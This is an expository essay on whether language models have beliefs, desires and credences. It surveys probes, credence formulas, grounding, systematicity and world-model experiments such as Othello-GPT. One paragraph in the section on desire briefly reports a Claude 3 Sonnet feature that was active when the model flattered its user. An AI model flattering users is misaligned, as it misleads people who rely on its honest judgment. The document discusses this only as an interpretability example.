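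Language models often process text that calls for something like acceptance. To continue a story in which Paris is in Italy, a model has to keep track of where Paris is in the story. A vector that did so would guide the output and could fit together with the model's other representations, so it might satisfy use and coherence. It would fail accuracy only because Paris is not in Italy, so the accuracy test would not exclude a similar vector for a true statement in a story. Researchers can better separate belief from acceptance by varying the context. If one vector represents "Paris is in Italy" as true within the story while another still represents it as false, the second is the better candidate for a belief. If the only vector researchers can find changes with every prompt, it looks more like acceptance. The factuality direction that Yang and colleagues studied did depend on the prompt,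 so researchers have to take this possibility seriously.

A probe meant to detect beliefs could detect desires instead. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that if a model had desires about propositions, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the propositions' truth, a probe could predict which propositions were true by detecting the desires.

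### Degrees of belief

Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences would work even if models had them.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, since the model chooses its words partly at random and may reply differently each time. If 95 out of 100 replies named David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, that would suggest 95 percent confidence that he directed it. The count depends on a setting called temperature, a number by which the model divides the token scores before applying softmax. If "yes" scores 2 points higher than "no" and no other answer is possible,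 the probability of "yes" is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2, even though the model's weights are the same. Keeling and Street think that sampling from the full range of tokens at a temperature of 1 would remove this distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences.

A third method uses the model's output probabilities directly. Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to the question "Is it the case that p?", call the total as(p), and do the same for all the ways of dissenting to get ds(p). The credence is then

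cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If "yes" and its equivalents have a total probability of 0.48, "no" and its equivalents have 0.12, and irrelevant or evasive replies have the rest, the credence is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. Excluding the irrelevant and evasive replies avoids treating a refusal to answer as doubt.

Keeling and Street consider a rule of the same form and reject it because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. There is also no obvious way to combine a 70 percent chance of "yes" with a 12 percent chance of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out because a model ought to say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check whether it does so if those words were part of the measure of its credence. That seems right, but it doesn't answer another objection from Keeling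 and Street, that the probabilities change when someone rewords the question. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that the formula would fail for a model that lies, because it measures what the model is disposed to say.

An internal measure might avoid some of these difficulties, but Keeling and Street note that a model could represent truth and falsehood without representing degrees of confidence. A vector might correctly sort sentences as true or false but have no strength that rises and falls with the evidence.

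### What would make a vector a desire

The theories are less specific about desire. Chalmers starts from what he calls the belief-desire-action principle, roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. So a desire should produce different actions when beliefs change. A robot that wants milk should go to the fridge if it believes the milk is there and to the shop if it believes the fridge is empty. A vector that sent it to the fridge in both cases would be more like a habit.

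Probes are also harder to train for desires. A researcher can use an atlas to label sentences about cities as true or false, but has no comparable reference for what a model wants. Chalmers makes this point about goals in general, and also warns about features with psychological names. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered its user, and named it after sycophancy. A person can be sycophantic without having the goal of being sycophantic, or even the concept. The feature may therefore correspond to a trait of the model's behaviour without representing anything the model wants.

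### Generalized attitudes and thought logs

Chalmers suggests a way to study models without first deciding whether they have minds. He introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which represent things and guide action as beliefs and desires do, but don't have to be mental states. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70 degrees. The content of these attitudes doesn't have to be sentence-like either, as when a mouse represents places in a map-like way. He thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are partly verbal.

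The main use Chalmers proposes for these attitudes is thought logging. A thought logger would take the computational facts about a system, possibly with facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. More elaborate logs would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. He expects the work to take decades.

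Current methods produce only parts of such a log. A standard probe needs separate training for each proposition, so it cannot detect a thought that nobody anticipated. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but most of these seem to represent concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. If the features for killing and for humans are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. One group has trained probes to detect which name goes with which country in a short text, for example that Greg lives in Italy, but this method works only for the kinds of facts its designers chose in advance.

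Propositions may also be the wrong unit for describing what a network does. Much of human thinking seems to consist of images and sensations, which sentences like "I am imagining a picnic table" describe poorly. Ordinary talk of beliefs also ignores how much computation a conclusion takes. On Chalmers's account, a system that believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. But the difference between storing a fact and being able to derive it may be what matters most for understanding a network. Chalmers would restrict the log to active or significant attitudes. He also accepts that better categories may replace belief and desire, but expects that explanations will always need something like goals and models of the world.

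Generalized attitudes make it much easier to say yes to the question of whether language models have attitudes. Since thermostats have them too, that answer leaves open whether a model believes anything in the sense in which people do. The theories that do address that question call for different kinds of evidence:

| Theory or criterion | Demand on the vectors | Relevant experiment |
|---|---|---|
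| Representationalism | They have the right content and the right causal role | Read a vector with a probe, then alter it and observe the output |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | None directly | See whether beliefs and desires explain the model's choices |
| Interpretationism (Lewis) | They fit the best overall account of the system | Combine internal and behavioural evidence |
| Dispositionalism | They help to produce stable tendencies | Reword a question and compare the answers |
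| Teleological theories | Training favoured them because they track something | Compare models trained on accurate and inaccurate text |
| Truth as the standard of belief (Hofweber and colleagues) | Training shaped them to be true | Examine the training history, and compare base and post-trained models |
| Four criteria (Herrmann and Levinstein) | They are accurate, coherent, uniform and in use | Add negations, paraphrase, change the subject, and steer |
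| Generalized attitudes (Chalmers) | They represent things and guide action, with or without a mind | Build a thought log and check it against what the model does |

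## Arguments that such vectors could not be beliefs

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that any experiment on a network's vectors could reveal a belief. They variously argue that a network has no separate part for each belief, that its vectors lack the structure of a thought, that vectors learned from text have no connection to the world, that they serve only to predict words, and that belief requires consciousness. If one of these arguments is sound, the experiments might be irrelevant, or they might simply need to show more.

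### Separate beliefs

People ordinarily treat beliefs as separate items. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A detective who knows that the hotel was closed and that the train was cancelled may have used just one of these facts to infer that the butler is lying. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, call this assumption propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs have meanings, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete. Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that one belief can cause an action or inference while another plays no part in it.

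To show how a network could violate this assumption, they built a small one, Network A, that classifies sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Eight input numbers encode the animal and eight encode the attribute. These feed four hidden units, which feed a single output. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

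Network A has 73 weights and biases (numbers added at each unit), and each helps encode many propositions. Nothing in the network corresponds to "Dogs have fur" alone. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that piece of stored information contributed to a particular output. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. A slightly longer or shorter list would have produced another set of weights. The networks that store "Dogs have fur" therefore share no feature that a theory of units and weights could describe, whereas common sense treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as psychologically alike in that respect.

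They concluded that if networks of this kind turned out to be the best account of human memory, there would be no such things as beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They took no position on whether human memory works this way. A language model is a network, so the question is whether it is one of the relevant kind.

One candidate for a separate belief is the pattern of activation that a proposition produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reject it because beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. A network also has only one such pattern at a time. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

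They conceded that a network might store propositions separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. A network with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the input for "Dogs have fur" is (1, 1) and the input for "Fish have eggs" is (1, −1). The output is the dot product of the input with the weights, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "no verdict". The weights (½, ½) give 1 for dogs and 0 for fish. Storing the proposition about fish as well requires changing the weights to (1, 0), which give 1 for both. Both weights have changed, so neither alone holds the new proposition. But the change as a whole, the vector (½, −½), gives 1 for fish and 0 for dogs. Subtracting it from the new weights deletes the proposition about fish and keeps the one about dogs.

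Large networks are not this simple, because their inputs overlap and their units are not linear. Still, two sets of weights can differ in many places even if each fact is stored separately. Researchers can test whether they can change one fact in a language model without disturbing the others.

Directions also weaken the case against activation patterns. A single pattern can be the sum of many feature vectors, so it need not have a single content. If researchers can remove one component and leave the rest, they can ask which component had an effect. The problem of duration remains, because a component lasts no longer than the pattern it belongs to.

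The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief when faced with strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, which seems to rule out beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the activations do respond to evidence within a conversation, for example when a user gives the model a few examples or corrects it. On their view, Helton's argument could allow a model to have momentary beliefs but no stored ones. This fits poorly with the demand that beliefs last, because no state of a model in use both lasts and responds to evidence, whereas human beliefs typically do both.

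Experiments are still relevant under both arguments, which imply that researchers should look for a persistent state that they can isolate and that changes with the evidence.

### The structure of a thought

According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking takes place in a mental language with words that combine into sentences. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Rescorla 2019) traces the idea back through medieval philosophy and credits Jerry Fodor with reviving it in the 1970s. On Fodor's version, to believe that whales are mammals is to have a mental sentence that means whales are mammals and plays the role of a belief. Philosophers say such a sentence is in the "belief box". The same sentence in the "desire box" would be a wish that whales were mammals.

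In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) based an argument for mental sentences on what they called systematicity. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might be able to say only one, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Thought seems to be systematic too, probably in other animals as well as in people. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. The natural explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

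Adding concept vectors would lose track of which concept plays which role, because John + loves + girl is the same vector as girl + loves + John. A network could instead have one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. But Fodor and Pylyshyn object that if those features are basic and unrelated, nothing explains why a system that has one should also have the other. They accept that networks represent things, but conclude that a network could at most be the machinery on which a symbol-using mind runs, as a computer's circuits run a program.

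Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, described a way for vectors to represent how parts are arranged. The method, called the tensor product, multiplies the vector for a role by the vector for whatever fills it. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a fuller treatment, explains that each unit multiplies one feature of the role by one feature of the filler, and the network adds up the results for all the role-filler pairs.

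For example, let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of a role gives a table. John as lover has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the girl as loved has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum, which represents "John loves the girl", has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). "The girl loves John" has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two thoughts have different representations. To recover the lover, the network takes the dot product of each row with the lover role (1, 1) and divides by 2. This gives (1, 0), which is John, for the first table and (0, 1), which is the girl, for the second. Both tables are built from the same vector for John, so a system that can build one has the components to build the other.

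Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a network may use tensor products but doesn't have to. Systematic thought would then depend on how someone happened to set up the network, which wouldn't explain why all minds have it. Simulations support the claim that the set-up matters. The paper *Systematicity* compared people with several types of network and found that two widely used types generalised less than people did, while networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation.

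Transformers have no built-in roles of this kind, but training can produce something similar. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt examined how language models track which attribute belongs to which thing. Given the text "Greg lives in Italy. Anna lives in Japan.", the model adds matching tags, which Feng and Steinhardt call binding ID vectors, to the activations for "Greg" and "Italy", and a different matching pair to those for "Anna" and "Japan". The tags occupy a dedicated subspace, a set of directions within the larger activation space.

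Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt later used this subspace to build propositional probes. Simple probes first detect which positions in the text mention a person and which mention a country. The method then compares the activations at those positions within the binding subspace to match people with countries, and produces statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same kinds of facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

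Binding vectors partly meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand. The activation for "Greg" has one part that depends on who he is and another that marks what he is paired with, so the same parts can combine in new ways. Binding vectors also improve on an ordinary probe because the pairing is already in the activations, whereas a probe could combine information that the model never combines.

However, a shared tag shows only that Greg and Italy are linked. He might live there, have left, or refuse to visit. The probes can produce "LivesIn" because they work with a short, fixed list of relations, and only one of them fits a person and a country. A tag that joins two concepts yields only the simplest kind of proposition, while ordinary thoughts also contain "not", "if" and "everyone", and may include other thoughts, as in "Anna doubts that Greg lives in Italy". The tags also don't mark the proposition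 as a belief, a desire or any other attitude. They record what the text says, which a model has to track whether the text is a news report or a fairy tale.

Behavioural tests of systematicity have had mixed results. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that handles "A is B" fails with "B is A". According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers trained on artificial languages were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence patterns, but failed almost completely on new patterns, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced much of the failure to accidental features of the test's notation, and removing these improved performance significantly. Another transformer, trained to follow chains of variable assignments in small programs, started with shallow shortcuts but eventually learned a general procedure that worked whatever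 the variables were. So networks can acquire the relevant abilities, though it is less clear how far large language models rely on them.

Even if beliefs must resemble sentences, vectors could therefore still be beliefs, but researchers would have to find concepts that the model has combined in the right way and show that it uses the combination. Those who allow map-like beliefs deny that beliefs must resemble sentences, so they would not require this evidence.

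### Connecting vectors to the world

Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more symbols. Goldstein and Levinstein quote his concern that the meaning of a machine's symbols would be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the version of the problem that affects language models the vector grounding problem. A model replaces words with vectors, but if it learns the vectors only from other words, they seem to relate words only to other words, as the dictionary does.

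In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on the islands. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will not know how to reply, because it cannot connect the words to things. They predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would likewise fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

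That is a prediction about behaviour, and the behaviour of language models counts against it. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Chatbots can also explain how to build a catapult, though their training text includes engineering manuals and histories of sieges, whereas the octopus has heard only two people's messages. A critic can still call a model's vectors meaningless, but would have to accept that this need not affect what the model can do.

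Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent. It carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will write. But the story leaves out whether it has an internal state that mirrors the catapult's structure and influences its predictions. They also think a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists did about microbes before anyone could see them. Researchers can look for such internal states in a language model, though not in the octopus.

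Another difficulty comes from externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water", yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Likewise, two models trained on identical text from the two planets could have identical weights, yet their vectors for "water" would be about different liquids. No probe or intervention could detect this difference, so experiments on vectors can never fully determine their content, though this doesn't show that the vectors have none.

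Externalism also offers a reply to the grounding problem. On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming. Speakers can therefore refer to a person they know almost nothing about, or have badly wrong beliefs about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model belongs to the linguistic community whose words it uses. The people who wrote "Paris" in the training text were referring to Paris, and the model would inherit that reference.

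Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about activations. Cats caused people to write about them, and this text caused the model to have cat-related activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A state can even represent something that is neither its cause nor its effect. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Appealing to a linguistic community to explain how a model's words refer can be circular. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Intentions are themselves propositional attitudes, so relying on them assumes part of what is in dispute. Some philosophers discussed by Millière and Buckner avoid the circularity by dropping the requirement, since children and people who speak involuntarily can also pass on a name. Others hold that a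 model's design can replace the intention, because a system built to reproduce how people use words will preserve what those words refer to.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald propose that models are a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human text it derives from. But they note that a model may introduce a new name, such as a name for part of a picture it has made from keyboard characters, and no earlier use of the name can explain what it refers to. They suggest attributing to the model the intention needed for the name to refer, if this best explains the model's behaviour. This again raises the question of whether models have attitudes.

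Even if a model's words refer to things, that wouldn't make its vectors beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. Whether those sentences mean anything when the reader says them is a separate question from whether the reader has beliefs. Something can also contain meaningful sentences without believing them, as a library does.

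Another response is to deny that meaning always depends on reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither picks out an object in the world. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and text contains many of these relations. This view does not easily explain how a thought can be true or false of the world, and it implies that changing one concept could change the meaning of all the others.

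Mollo and Millière instead appeal to selection during training. Like Hofweber and colleagues, they emphasize post-training, which they think can give internal states the function of tracking the world. On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because a photograph also enters a model as numbers, and what matters is the function that training selected the resulting vectors to perform. Goldstein and Levinstein give images more weight. They argue that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process pictures and words in a shared space, so even a successful argument against text-only models would not show that transformers in general cannot represent the world.

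The strength of the grounding argument depends on how direct a connection to the world it requires. If beliefs about cats required sensory contact with the world, experiments on a text-only model could never reveal any. That may seem too strict, since people have beliefs about Julius Caesar that they learned entirely from texts. A defender can answer that people understand those texts through ideas such as "man" and "knife" that they acquired through their senses, and that a text-only model has no such ideas. If an indirect connection is enough, a text-only model could meet the requirement, and researchers would have to consider where its training text came from as well as what is in its vectors.

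### Predicting words and representing facts

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions, but the model has answered only the one about text. If predicting text is all a model does, there would seem to be no reason for its internal states to track what is true.

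In one version of this reasoning, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, a model does nothing but predict tokens because pretraining minimises its errors in predicting them. But a training objective does not fully describe the system it produces. The inference also leaves out post-training, which optimises a model for other things. Developers now train models on mathematical and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, which connects reward to correctness more closely than human ratings do.

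Predicting text can require keeping track of facts. For example, a story might say that Ann passes a coin back and forth between her hands several times, and then continue "The coin is now in her". If a model doesn't keep track of the coin, the best it can do is give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, for a penalty of 0.69. A model that does keep track can give the correct word a probability near 1, for a penalty near 0. Training therefore favours weights that keep track of the coin. In a more realistic example from Goldstein and Levinstein, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

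As with the myth about bulls, the advantage of keeping track of the coin depends on the writers. Suppose they lose track and name the wrong hand at random 30 percent of the time. The best possible prediction then gives the correct hand a probability of 0.7, with an average penalty of 0.61, so keeping track of the coin reduces the penalty by only 0.08. If the writers are right half the time, it doesn't reduce the penalty at all. But if they nearly always name the wrong hand on purpose, keeping track becomes useful again, because predicting their answer requires knowing where the coin is. Keeping track of the truth can therefore improve a model's predictions even when its training text is false, but the model still learns to output whatever the writers would say.

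Goldstein and Levinstein also object that the parrot argument would wrongly imply that people understand nothing, since human learning involves a great deal of pattern recognition too. They hold that whether a system understands depends on what it develops through training.

Millière and Buckner discuss a subtler version of the objection from the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that a model's evidence consists entirely of facts about words, such as how probable the word "bananas" is. To reach a conclusion about bananas, the model would have to infer facts about fruit from facts about text, which they consider unsound. Since thinking has to be at least somewhat rational, they conclude that a model could at best think about words. Millière and Buckner note that this argument is less convincing if training can give models representations of things outside language.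 The argument also seems too strict about evidence. Astronomers reasonably infer facts about stars from marks on a detector because stars help explain the marks, and bananas likewise help explain what people write about them.

Experiments therefore remain relevant, but the objection affects their design. A vector that separates true sentences from false ones may be tracking what people tend to write. To find out, researchers need cases where what people usually write differs from the facts, such as popular myths, unlikely truths and stories with an unreliable narrator.

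### Whether belief requires consciousness

A final argument is that only conscious beings can believe things. If that is true, and language models are not conscious, then no vector in a language model is a belief, however accurate and well connected it is and regardless of how the network stores or acquires information. John Searle held a view of this kind, on which a state can be mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. Goldstein and Levinstein mention theories on which representation itself depends on basic properties of experience, but they set these aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have such properties.

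The argument that belief requires consciousness is more plausible as a claim about the believer than about each belief, since people keep their beliefs while asleep. A sleeping person could wake up and consciously consider whether Paris is the capital of France, while a system without experience has no point of view from which anything could seem true or false. However, explanations that appeal to beliefs seldom mention experience. "She went to the shop because she believed it was open" seems to explain her action equally well whether or not she ever consciously thought about it being open.

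Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are probably not conscious. Some think consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living bodies, which would exclude any computer. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states and a "global workspace" that shares information among specialised parts. Developers might be able to add them. The public is less doubtful, with 67 percent of American adults in one survey attributing at least some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT.

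Some philosophers avoid the dispute over whether belief requires consciousness by defining notions that leave consciousness out. Chalmers notes that Eric Schwitzgebel has introduced one such notion, a modified form of belief called "belief*", and Chalmers's own generalized attitudes are another. These notions are enough for predicting what a model will do, but they don't answer the objection that only a conscious being can have beliefs.

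Knowing everything about a model's vectors would not settle whether belief requires consciousness. If two systems processed information and acted in exactly the same way, but only one had experiences, experiments on their vectors would give the same results for both. Someone who defines belief by its causal role would say that both have beliefs, while someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would say that only one does. Experiments could still matter indirectly if consciousness depends on how information moves through a system, since researchers could check a model for something like a global workspace. But if belief requires consciousness and consciousness requires living tissue, nothing found in a model's vectors could show that it believes anything.

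## Models trained on small worlds whose true state is known

When a probe separates true sentences about cities from false ones, it is hard to tell whether it detects truth or something that usually accompanies truth. This is less of a problem with models trained on a small artificial world, such as a board game. Researchers know the complete state of the game after every move, so they can compare it with the model's vectors. They can also edit the vectors to represent a change in one part of that state and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

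### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two language models, BART and T5, on short texts about simple situations. One set of texts, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other comes from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. Both leave many consequences unstated. For example, a player can empty a chest by taking the only key in it without the text stating that the chest is now empty.

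The researchers trained the models further on these texts, then fitted linear probes to predict an object's current state from the vectors at the words for that object. BART and T5 keep both halves of the original transformer, and attention in the first half runs in both directions, so the vector at an early word can reflect later events. The probe on T5 got every fact right for 97 percent of the objects in TextWorld and 76 percent of the beakers in Alchemy. Assuming that nothing changed would have scored 74 and 63 percent, so the gain in Alchemy was modest. The probe recovered the whole situation without error only 54 percent of the time in TextWorld and 14 percent in Alchemy. T5 did nearly as well on single objects without the extra training, which suggests that most of the ability came from pretraining on ordinary text.

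To test whether the models use this information, Belinda Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same opening. One text then described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. The researchers copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first. No real text had produced this combination of vectors, but it should represent both beakers as empty. With the copied vectors, 75 percent of T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 38 and 29 percent in the unedited runs.

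The models' vectors thus track the situation a text describes, including some things the text doesn't state, and the models' output depends on these vectors. But the beakers in the texts were imaginary, so tracking what a text implies about them is closer to accepting a premise than to believing it.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several squares, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

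In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network was given no information about the board, the rules, or which squares are adjacent. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

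They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer reduced the error rate to 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe on the untrained network was wrong about 26 percent of the time, so the probe was evidently using something the network had learned in training.

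The main evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board comes from editing the network's representation of it. Kenneth Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's readout showed a different disc there, and let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because the network partly undid it, presumably by drawing on unedited activations from earlier moves. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board and counted the mistakes. The average was 0.12 mistakes per case, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edits worked just as well for board positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 mistakes. The network can't have memorised which moves follow such positions, since they never occur in its training data.

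Linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to predict whether each disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced these labels with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and linear probes were then up to 99.6 percent accurate. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is then r × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add r and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them, so it could not recover the colour even if the vectors contained both numbers.

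The new labels made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations changed a disc, with an average of 0.10 mistakes, and adding an "empty" vector removed one, with an average of 0.02. So a probe can fail to find information that the network has if the researcher's categories differ from the network's. "Mine" is only the researchers' shorthand. The network plays both sides, and nothing suggests that it represents either as itself.

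### Many local rules

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is simpler than the process that produces it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that many of the network's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward layers, follow simple logical rules. Some detect disc patterns that make a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed that these neurons affect the prediction of that move. Others help to work out the state of the board. For example, one early neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, so the network needs others for the rest of the board.

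In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before the layer where the complete board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.11 mistakes, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

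A vector can represent a position even if the network computed it with many local rules, just as people can reach beliefs through rules of thumb. But the local rules count against saying that Othello-GPT understands the game's general rule, because a person who understands trapping can apply it anywhere on the board. Unless Othello-GPT also has a general procedure that nobody has found, it has something like beliefs about where the discs are, but not about why they change colour.

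### Probabilities over hidden states

The moves in an Othello game determine the position completely. Most text leaves its causes uncertain, so the best a predictor can do is to assign them probabilities. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a 0 or a 1 at each step. It prints "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a "1" should raise the probability of A to

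0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

After each symbol, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The probability that it is in A before the next symbol is therefore 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. A second "1" would raise this to 0.85, and a "0" would lower it to 0.38. Statisticians call the observer's current probabilities, here (0.68, 0.32), a belief state. In general, if η is the old belief state and x is the new symbol, the new belief state is

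η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine prints x and moves from one given state to another. The symbol 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the machine prints "1", the matrix has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the total of 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.32) again.

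In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states. Every belief state about this machine is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The belief states that the machine's output can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared in held-out data when they fitted the map to only a fifth of the inputs. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre.

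A second machine printed two random bits, followed by a bit that depended on whether the first two matched. Some of its belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The network represented these states differently, even though predicting the next symbol doesn't require distinguishing them. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the full pattern only by combining activations from all layers. These results are direct evidence against the idea that training to predict the next token produces only states about the next token.

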